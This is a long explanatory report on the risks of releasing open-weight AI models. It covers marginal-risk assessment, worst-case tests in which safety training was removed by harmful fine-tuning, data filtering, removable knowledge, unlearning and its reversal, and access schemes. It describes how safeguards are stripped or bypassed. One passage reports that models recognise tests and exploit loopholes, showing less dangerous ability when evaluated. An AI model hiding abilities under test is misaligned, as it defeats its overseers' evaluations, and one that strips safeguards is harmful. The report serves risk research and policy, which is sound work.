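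Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings in October. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that China's AI industry needed more safety testing and that he expected its leading laboratories to introduce corrective measures.

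## Estimating the added risk before a release

The tests of GLM-5.3 measured what the model can do. Before publishing weights, a developer also needs to know how much risk the release would add to what existing models and other tools already make possible, which researchers call marginal risk. If criminals can already get the same help from a search engine, an older open model or a poorly guarded chatbot, one more model adds little risk.

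In the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues noted a broad consensus that the risks of open models should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds. Their definition also covers releases that lower a risk, which might happen if a model helped defenders more than attackers. Marginal risk is much harder to measure than to define, because evaluators have to choose what to compare the new model with and predict what attackers will do.

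### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step assessment based on threat modelling, a method from computer security. The assessor repeats the steps for each kind of misuse. The table shows the two cases they worked through, as things stood in early 2024.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people without consent |
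|---|---|---|
| Threat: who might do what, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People used Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images of women |
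| Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model | Vast numbers of images, and fine-tuned models that let non-experts target a particular person |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can search their own software with the same tools | Platforms can act against specialised models, but general ones are already everywhere |
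| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing older models even if new ones have strong safeguards |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but considerable risk in producing sexual images. The many deepfake models that researchers later counted on Civitai support the conclusion about sexual images. The conclusion about software flaws now looks weak because, by Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 finds flaws about as well as the leading closed models, and attackers can download it as easily as defenders can. Defenders who had early access to Claude Mythos Preview got a head start, so the assumption that defenders have better tools still partly holds, but only for that group and for a matter of months.

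The steps are useful mainly because they require people to be specific. Researchers often discuss "cyber risk" as a single thing, for example, although writing malware and finding security flaws call for different defences and need separate assessments. In biology, an open model may give accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but much of this information is also on the internet. Two 2024 studies cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that language models did not significantly improve access to it. Finding information also may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack.

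They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong. An incomplete study doesn't show whether open models increase a risk.

The estimate of added risk depends heavily on how the assessor treats the safeguards around the closed model used for comparison. A developer could find that its open model adds no risk because it ignored the filters and monitoring around a closed model of similar ability, or find a large added risk because it assumed those safeguards never fail. Kapoor and colleagues warn against taking the safety of a closed release for granted, and ask assessors to examine how well its safeguards work. Few outsiders can do this thoroughly, since the company running the service holds most of the records.

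Even a complete assessment isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. The six steps leave out the benefits of releasing a model and the drawbacks of withholding it, and they cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### How small increases add up

Another weakness of marginal risk is that small increases can add up across releases. Suppose an attacker has a 2.0 percent chance of carrying out a certain attack with existing tools, and developers agree that they may publish any model that raises this chance by no more than a tenth. The first release raises it to 2.2 percent, which its developer can fairly call a small change. The next developer compares its model with a world that already contains the first one, so it may raise the chance from 2.2 to 2.42 percent. After ten such releases, the chance is 2.0 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2 percent. If a thousand people attempt the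 attack, about 52 will succeed instead of 20, although every model passed its assessment.

Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 edition of their report that small increases can add up in this way even when each one seems acceptable. The problem comes from moving the starting point. If the developers in the example had measured every model against the original 2.0 percent and set a limit of 3.0 percent, the fifth release, at 3.2 percent, would have failed.

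A fixed limit is hard to apply fairly. The fifth developer would have to hold back a model that added no more risk than each of the four models released before it, and a competitor might publish a similar one the next month. The limit works only if all developers accept it or a government imposes it.

The example also assumes that defences stay the same. If defenders reduced the attacker's chance of success by a tenth after each release, that chance would end at about 1.8 percent, slightly lower than where it began. This is why Kapoor and colleagues include the ease of defending. Whether defenders can keep up depends on the type of attack. A company can install a software update in a day, but a country needs years to build its ability to detect and treat a new disease.

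### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models used to report how often the published version refused harmful requests, but that figure means little once someone removes the refusals. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this worst-case test, run on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two.

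The assumed attackers were a skilled team with good training software, at least a million dollars' worth of computing time and the ability to collect specialist data. They could not build a comparable model from scratch. This condition matters because attackers who could do so would gain little from the release.

The researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with practice puzzles. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve AI systems, but the researchers left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level. They didn't publish the modified weights.

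On biology tasks, they compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse. On hacking tasks, they compared it only with the ordinary o3, which rarely refused them.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
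| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
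| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Testing only the published version is misleading. On the long-answer test, that version scored zero because it refused to answer, but the modified version scored above 20 percent, the researchers' estimate for human experts. The modified version was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training specifically for that skill.

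The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures, such as misjudging time limits and abandoning promising approaches too early, had little to do with security. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries to reach a 75 percent success rate on the professional puzzles. An attacker privately searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

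OpenAI went ahead mainly because the modified model generally did worse than o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, that level means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The researchers found that other open models already came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. They concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology but wouldn't significantly advance the most capable models. OpenAI says these results were among the considerations in its decision.

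When the researchers compared gpt-oss with other open models, they didn't give the other models the same harmful training. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and probably overstated the risk gpt-oss added.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. It used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public couldn't access, to represent what attackers might obtain by bypassing o3's safeguards. If those safeguards stopped many attackers, gpt-oss gave them more capability than the scores suggest. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology a month earlier, so o3 was no longer its most worrying model in that field. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the best open and closed models were all within five percentage points of human experts on the test of unwritten know-how.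 A new model may add little risk because earlier models were already close to a dangerous level.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. The team used basic tools and a small set of training data that contained no real undiscovered software flaws. They compared models only by test scores, but an attacker may also care about how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a result that allowed it to release its product, but it published its methods in some detail and had SecureBio run part of the biology testing.

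In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only leading open model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release. The test is still a good example for other developers, but its findings on hacking are out of date. In Irregular's tests a little over a year later, GLM-5.3 completed three attack scenarios from start to finish.

### A laboratory trial with novices

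The biology tests for gpt-oss consisted of written questions, and a model that answers them well may still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. The best models now outscore experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. But such tests don't measure manual skill, and they can't show whether a novice would ask the right questions or could put the answers into practice over a long series of tasks.

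Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. Independent assessors judged the results. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before they learned which results came from which group, so they couldn't pick a convenient method afterwards. They describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind.

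In the group with AI, 5.2 percent of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group. With about 77 people in each group, that is roughly four people against five, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which are more informative because many more people completed a single task than the whole sequence. They estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval covers effects ranging from reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

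The trial is good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't show whether they gave modest help or none. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 percent to 1.4 times that, or about 9.2 percent. Detecting a rise of one tenth, the size of each step in the invented example, would take more than 20,000 in each group. Nobody is likely to run a laboratory trial that large before every release, so developers could approve a long series of small increases without being able to measure any of them.

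The models in the trial are also old now. Open models trail closed ones by some months, so the result applies best to open models published up to about early 2026. Applying it to newer ones assumes that better answers from a model still don't lead to better laboratory work. People may also have become better at using AI since the trial.

Hong and colleagues tested novices, whereas Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled and well-funded team. But novices can download models that skilled teams have modified. Neither study tested this combination. Doing so would require giving novices a model that experts had trained to be as harmful as possible, which could be done safely with harmless biological tasks that need the same skills.

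### Later gains from old weights

A test on release day measures what people can get out of the weights with the methods available then. Bengio and colleagues report that AI's recent progress increasingly comes from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. These include further training for specific tasks and giving a model more computing time to work through a problem before it answers. Anyone with a copy of older weights can try many of these techniques on them.

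Zhipu's improvement of GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 is a recent example, although an outside team would have needed much of Zhipu's skill and computing power to get the same result from the public weights. Smaller efforts can also improve a model. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 research in which training on a few examples, together with longer reasoning, raised a model well above its advertised results. They use "capability overhang" to mean ability that a model has but nobody has yet drawn out, and say that researchers understand it poorly in open models.

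Better tools have a similar effect. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser and a terminal for typing commands, but noted that earlier studies had got better results from models by adding software that tracks a long task and hands parts of it to other copies of the model. Falling prices also help attackers, because a method that takes hundreds of attempts may be too expensive in the year of a release but affordable two years later.

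A new way to get more out of an old model adds nothing to what attackers already have if developers have since published a better model without lasting protection, as they usually have. If developers stopped publishing such models, or found safeguards that attackers couldn't remove, the older weights would become the best available to anyone planning harm. Improving those weights would then matter a great deal and would make the new restrictions less effective.

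OpenAI allowed for some later progress by using its own most effective training methods, which few attackers would have had at the time. But it couldn't test methods that didn't exist yet. A developer can leave a margin for them by refusing to publish a model whose modified version comes close to a dangerous level. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, since nobody can predict how much future methods will improve a given model.

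Tests before release have also become less reliable because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model might therefore show less of a dangerous ability in a test than in use. Further training can bring out some hidden abilities, which is another reason to test modified versions, but it may not reveal them all.

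### What recent papers ask developers to test

In 2026, several papers proposed ways to turn these lessons into a routine for developers. They agree that refusal rates aren't enough and that a developer should test what its model could do after an attacker has changed it. They differ mainly on what current practice lacks.

Zhang thinks developers often fail to say which attacker they have in mind. He asks them to specify, before testing, the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. He compares this to registering a medical trial in advance. His approach would make it easier to see why two assessments disagree. OpenAI's study, for example, specified the attacker's skill and budget but not how many months the team would keep working. Zhang deliberately leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

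Casper and colleagues see the lack of common tests as the larger gap. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in many other ways, and protections that hold against one kind of change may fail against another. Even a single kind of attack has many settings, and trying all of them would be impractical. Without agreed tests, a developer can choose tests that its model passes, or add superficial safeguards that improve its score but do little to stop an attacker.

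Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give the most complete instructions in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Zhipu and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They say that testing the model after harmful fine-tuning is necessary before release. They also say that outside auditors should have full access to the weights, and that developers should compare the model with existing tools and closed models. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after any major change to the training, the tools the model can use or how it is released.

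The framework also sets a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. An ability acceptable behind a company's filters and monitoring may be unacceptable in public weights, because one release reaches ordinary users, skilled programmers and well-funded teams at once. To set the threshold, developers weigh the model's abilities, its likely attackers and the conditions of its use against how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

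The result places a model in one of three zones. The developer may publish the weights in the green zone, should restrict access or widen it in stages in the yellow zone, and should suspend the release in the red zone. A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk remains broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. This standard is demanding for the company that published GLM-5.3, because Anthropic could remove that model's safeguards cheaply. The framework nevertheless presents the model's staged release as a good example.

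One part of the framework could bring back the problem of moving starting points. Developers would test an open model most thoroughly if it exceeds the best closed models, run standard tests if it matches them, and use lighter measures if it is well behind. As closed models improve, a model that would once have needed the strictest tests can qualify for lighter measures, although it is just as dangerous as before. Tse and colleagues seem aware of this, because they also ask developers to review periodically whether the total risk from successive releases calls for a different threshold. They don't say who should do this when the releases come from several competing companies.

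*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar system of tiers, in which a developer shares more of a model as evidence of its safety grows. But the AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests are better at revealing danger than at proving safety. A model that doesn't show a dangerous ability in a test may lack it, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out.

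Anthropic had this difficulty with a closed model the same month. Zhang reports that even after extensive tests, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out the next level of danger might soon become "difficult or impossible". A company with such unclear results can still release a closed model cautiously, but the developer of an open model has to make a final decision before it publishes the weights.

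## Guardrails that can be put in place before release

If testing shows that a modified version of a model comes close to a dangerous level, the developer can still release the model with guardrails. It can train a version without the dangerous knowledge, try to make the weights harder to alter, attach conditions to their use, or give them only to people it has vetted. Changes to the model itself carry over to every copy, but conditions and access rules depend on recipients to follow them.

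### Filtering the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, and fine-tuning can bring it out. Developers can instead use data filtering, which removes text on a dangerous subject before training begins so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this protects public weights. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-weight language model from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological weapons.

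Their filter had two steps. First, a simple program flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of documents were not flagged and needed no further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then identify which of the flagged documents were really about dangerous subjects. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. For the main stage of training, however, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total, because they preferred to delete too much rather than too little.

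The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons, rather than on real weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent of these questions right, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better on it than guessing. The researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated subjects, common sense and reading.

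The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker might, by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of related biology text. This took about 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjusting the weights. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, whereas protections that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back.

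Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and Casper and colleagues think attacks of this size may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more, but they argue that good training text is harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. This argument is reasonable but untested. If one attacker collected such material and shared it, or shared the retrained model, others would no longer face this obstacle.

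A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions based on 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. This is a serious gap now that many models can search the web. In some cases the model may add little, because a person who can find the right paper could read it without help. But Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than other people do, and the same may be true of models. They knew of no test of this in large models.

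Filtering has worked less well elsewhere. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's training data. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this reduced the model's lead over random guessing by a third. If guessing would score 25 percent, filtering would lower a score of 55 percent to 45. Casper and colleagues note that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the method matter, but developers seldom disclose how much data they removed or how they chose it.

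The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small and weaker than other open models of their size, and nobody had trained them to act as assistants. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining harmless text. Dangerous text also exists in many languages, and a developer who finds a gap in the filter after a long training run may have to start again.

Removing toxic text from training data has had mixed results. Some models trained without it were easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be insulting or to go along with a harmful request, so it can learn to do both from many kinds of text. The details of a laboratory procedure appear in far fewer documents. If this explanation is right, developers can use filtering to keep scientific knowledge out of a model, but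 not to make it behave well.

### Knowledge the developer can remove later

Filtering training data takes knowledge away from everyone who uses the model, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but a second training run is very expensive for a large model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called GRAM that aims to produce both versions in a single run.

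For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra weights to every layer of the model. During training on virology text, it sometimes leaves the general weights unchanged, so it updates the virology weights more often. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in weights that the developer can delete after training.

The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised programming. Deleting a subject's weights removed the model's ability in that subject almost as effectively as never training on it, and the removal largely withstood hostile fine-tuning. Each subject has its own group of weights, so the developer can choose among 16 combinations. Ordinary filtering would need a separate training run for each one. A simpler approach, training a model on filtered data and then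 teaching the sensitive subject to a small add-on, did about as well in the main tests.

GRAM also works better than ordinary filtering when the training text is imperfectly labelled. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the text, filtering let the unlabelled dangerous documents through. GRAM separated the subjects better, because the weights for a subject could still learn from unlabelled text about it.

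For an open release, a developer could delete the virology weights, publish the rest, and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved laboratories. People who download the public version would have to teach the model virology again, because the file wouldn't contain those weights.

So far this is only a laboratory result. The largest model in the study had 5 billion weights, while GLM-5.3 has about 150 times as many. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models. The researchers measured how well the models predicted the next token of a text, which isn't the same as how well they could help someone with a real task. They still have to work out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions.

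Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size in the deleted subject. But large models still contained more knowledge of that subject than small ones did, so a very large model could remain dangerous after the deletion.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Neither filtering nor GRAM helps a developer that has already trained its model. The developer can instead try unlearning, which means removing a subject from the finished model without damaging the rest. A related technique, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal calculations whenever the subject comes up. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make later changes to the weights fail, or at least take much more work. One common method is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until those attacks achieve less.

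Researchers who invent such methods often report that the methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but other researchers have usually undone them much faster. According to Casper and colleagues, the most resistant method withstood several hundred steps of fine-tuning in outside tests. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed subject defeated leading unlearning methods. This may be partly because developers prepare their models for only a few kinds of attack, and outsiders try others.

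Stronger protection also tends to make the model worse. *Beyond the Binary*, the proposal for tiers of release, calls TAR, a tamper-resistant method, promising. But O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. They noted that in earlier tests it had not held up well against fine-tuning, and had made models less fluent and weakened unrelated abilities.

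These methods probably fail because further training suppresses a finished model's knowledge more than it erases it. Roland and colleagues saw this with MaxEnt, an unlearning method they compared with GRAM. After hostile fine-tuning, the model was nearly as good at the supposedly forgotten subjects as one that had never unlearned them.

Circuit breaking wore off quickly even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. Like refusal training, it can therefore disappear by accident when a company fine-tunes the model.

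Unlike filtering, circuit breaking kept models from answering the biology questions even when they were given the abstract. Combining the two methods gave the best results in the study, protecting against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on false information about biological threats, on the theory that it would be harder to teach the facts to a model trained on falsehoods than to one with no knowledge of the subject. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough biological language to guess the answers.

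Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss methods of this kind, which is a good reason to fund more research. Casper and colleagues suggest applying tamper resistance for much longer or from the start of training. But a developer preparing a release today can't rely on tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues don't know whether anyone can make tampering hard enough to stop a serious attacker.

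### Filters and licences

A filter published along with the weights works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it. A bank has good reason to use one on its public chatbot, since an embarrassing answer could end up in the news, but someone planning a fraud has no such reason.

Tse and colleagues accept that anyone can bypass such filters, but still consider them useful for preventing accidental misuse and for giving other companies a starting point for their own protections. They also expect filters to deter unsophisticated users. This last claim is doubtful, because an unskilled person can download a copy that someone else has modified to run without a filter.

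Licences also rely on voluntary compliance, backed by the threat of a lawsuit. Terms such as Zhipu's security review for very large companies can influence a cloud company, which operates openly and has a lot to lose in court, but they have little effect on users the developer can't identify.

*Beyond the Binary* cites the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its models. Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. To enforce the licence, Meta would have to learn of a breach and then find a court whose decision the researchers would respect, and neither is likely when a foreign military is involved.

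The terms can also get lost as people modify and share a model. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on an original model don't reliably appear with the modified copies on hosting platforms. A business that downloads one of these copies might break the terms without having seen them.

Better ways of tracing models would make licences somewhat easier to enforce. Casper and colleagues describe methods for using a model's weights to infer which earlier model it was derived from, and for hiding a watermark in the weights. These methods could help a developer prove in court that a company is selling a modified version of the developer's model. A skilled person can defeat them with some effort, and they don't help if the developer never sees the modified version.

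### Staged and restricted access

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to produce misleading text in bulk, so it first published only a small version. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. OpenAI could have stopped at any point, but it couldn't have taken back the versions already published.

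Many developers now offer a finished model as a service first and publish the weights later, as Zhipu did after its two-week delay. Before publishing the weights, they can see how people use the model, including in ways nobody planned for.

A hosted stage is less useful for predicting what people will do once they can change the weights. Casper and colleagues mention a partial solution: letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The developer would allow harmful fine-tuning at this stage to observe it, so customers would have little reason to disguise it. This seems optimistic, because a criminal who knows that the weights will be released can wait a few weeks and fine-tune them in private.

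Competition also limits what a delay can achieve. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The extra tests helped OpenAI decide about its own model, but they did not affect when the public got models as capable as gpt-oss.

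Some researchers are looking for ways to share a model without giving up all control. Casper and colleagues describe three:

- **Splitting the model.** The developer publishes some layers and keeps the others on its servers, so nobody can run the model without its cooperation. Sending data back and forth for every token makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers.
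- **Tying it to hardware.** The weights run only on particular secure machines. This requires specialised equipment that many users and smaller developers can't afford.
- **Encrypting the weights.** Users need the developer's help to encrypt each request. Current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B.

Casper and colleagues treat these as possible steps on the way to a full release. None is ready for leading models.

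A developer can also give the complete weights to verified users only. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares this with UK Biobank, which vets applicants for its medical data and holds approved researchers to security standards. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA and lost control of the weights within a week.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of laboratories that receive a copy of the weights. If each laboratory independently has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking them, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10 percent with ten laboratories and about 63 percent with a hundred. A programme that is safe for a few partners may therefore not be safe for a whole research community.

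A sandbox avoids most of this risk because researchers use the model in a controlled environment and never receive the weights. Research on the model's internal workings would require a sandbox that lets people inspect the weights without copying them, which is harder to build. Any sandbox needs staff, computers and monitoring for as long as the research continues, whereas publishing the weights costs the developer almost nothing.

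### One model in the tiered scheme

The Centre for Future Generations combined these arrangements into a scheme in which access depends on how well the developer can show that a model is safe. It wrote the proposal in July 2025 and published it again as a research paper in February 2026. The tiers have no official numbers or names. In order of decreasing access, they are roughly as follows:

| Access | What people get | When it is appropriate |
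|---|---|---|
| Open download | The weights, for anyone | Evidence shows that release is safe enough, as it may for most models |
| Verified download | The weights, for approved researchers | The model is above a danger threshold but has clear scientific value |
| Sandbox | Use of the model without the weights | Research is worthwhile, but handing out copies is too risky |
| No release | Nothing | The developer can't make any form of release safe |

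Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at both programming and biology. The company runs worst-case tests and finds that the modified version is about as good at hacking as open models that are already public. In biology, though, it is much better than any of them at helping a beginner correct mistakes in work with viruses. The biology result rules out an open download, even though the hacking result alone might have allowed one.

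The company therefore starts with a sandbox. For three months, biosecurity specialists question the model and compare its advice with what they can find elsewhere. They confirm the danger and trace most of it to the model's detailed knowledge of virology. If they had found that anyone with access to the sandbox could copy down dangerous instructions, the company would have had to restrict it to its own testers.

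Some outside researchers now want to know whether the dangerous knowledge can be removed for good, and they need to change the weights to find out. The company gives copies to five laboratories with strong security and records who has them. It doesn't give copies to the hundreds of other researchers who have applied, because each additional copy makes a leak more likely.

Meanwhile, the company trains a second version on data without virology and repeats the worst-case tests. Even after hostile fine-tuning, this version is no more helpful with viruses than existing open models, so the company publishes its weights. The original stays with the five laboratories. If the second version had failed the tests, it would have stayed in the sandbox too.

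The example is simple because it assumes everyone agrees on how much help with viruses is too much. The Centre doesn't set this threshold. It wants government AI safety institutes to develop thresholds and tests with experts in fields such as biology, with formal international standards to follow eventually. It also suggests that developers present a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence.

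The scheme also can't stop a competitor from publishing a model with the same knowledge while the first company is still testing. The sandbox and the filtered version would then protect very little. The Centre more readily accepts another consequence, that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

### Which guardrails suit which dangers

No single guardrail works against every kind of misuse. The table matches the main dangers with the measures that seem most promising for each.

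| Danger | Most suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Data filtering, or removable knowledge such as GRAM's | The model can still use text that someone supplies |
| Cyberattacks | Staged access while defenders repair software | The protection ends when the weights are public |
| Sexual images of children | Leaving out whole categories of training images | Offenders can fine-tune the model on their own images |
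| Accidental harm to ordinary users | Refusal training and published filters | Anyone can remove them |
| Misuse by established companies | Licences | The developer has to discover the breach |

Filtering suits biology because the most dangerous knowledge is specialised and few users ever need it. A model that knows little virology can still write software, translate letters and explain tax rules. Would-be attackers also need laboratory skill and materials, so filtering doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, especially against people who lack the expertise to find the right papers or assemble a good set of training text.

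Filtering training data is less promising for image models. Since a generator can produce child sexual abuse images by combining other things it has learned, the developer would have to leave out all pictures of children or all pictures of naked people. Even then, offenders could fine-tune the model on images they already have, whereas a shortage of training material may protect a filtered language model. For this kind of harm, it matters more that hosting platforms remove modified models.

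Cyber skills are the hardest to remove because a programmer who can find flaws to fix them can usually also find flaws to exploit. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two abilities. Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity text in their experiment, but they measured only how well the model predicted such text. A model could predict it poorly and still be good at spotting mistakes in code.

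Zhipu's experience also suggests that filtering training data would do little to limit cyber abilities. GLM-5.3 gained its new ones in post-training, so deleting hacking articles from the original training data would probably not have prevented them. Anthropic warns that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. A developer could leave out programming altogether, but that would remove one of the main reasons people use these models.

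The most useful thing a developer can do before releasing a model with strong cyber skills is give defenders time. Software makers can repair flaws once they know about them, so a period of restricted access can permanently reduce what attackers can do with the weights. The developer could use the model to search widely used software for flaws, report what it finds, and base the release date on how many serious flaws have been repaired and how many users have installed the updates.

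## The arguments for and against open release

Companies, researchers and advocacy groups disagree about whether anyone should be able to make a developer delay or cancel an open release. Few want to ban open models altogether, and most people who call for guardrails want tests before release or conditions on it. In the summer of 2026, more than 270 organisations signed a letter in which they defended open models but accepted that these models carry real risks.

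### Calls for tests, conditions and bans

The demand closest to a ban came from protesters who gathered outside Meta's San Francisco building on 29 September 2023, about ten weeks after the company released Llama 2. According to the press notice in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), they wanted Meta to stop publishing its models' weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". The demand was narrower than a legal ban because it covered only one company. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, lists the protest among its past events but marks it "not officially PauseAI".

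The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, argued in a March 2024 comment to the NTIA that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that this won't cause significant harm. It accepted that the models of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that the value of outside research was a good reason to make them more open. But it wanted this condition to set a precedent for later, more capable models. It also wanted the government to audit developers and prevent releases that weren't in the public interest.

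In practice, this condition could come close to a ban on the most capable open models. MIRI also wrote that nobody can currently know the true limits of what a model can do. If so, developers can be confident only about clearly weak models. The Centre for Future Generations sets a similar condition in *Beyond the Binary*, but developers have more ways to meet it because its tiers let access grow with the evidence of safety.

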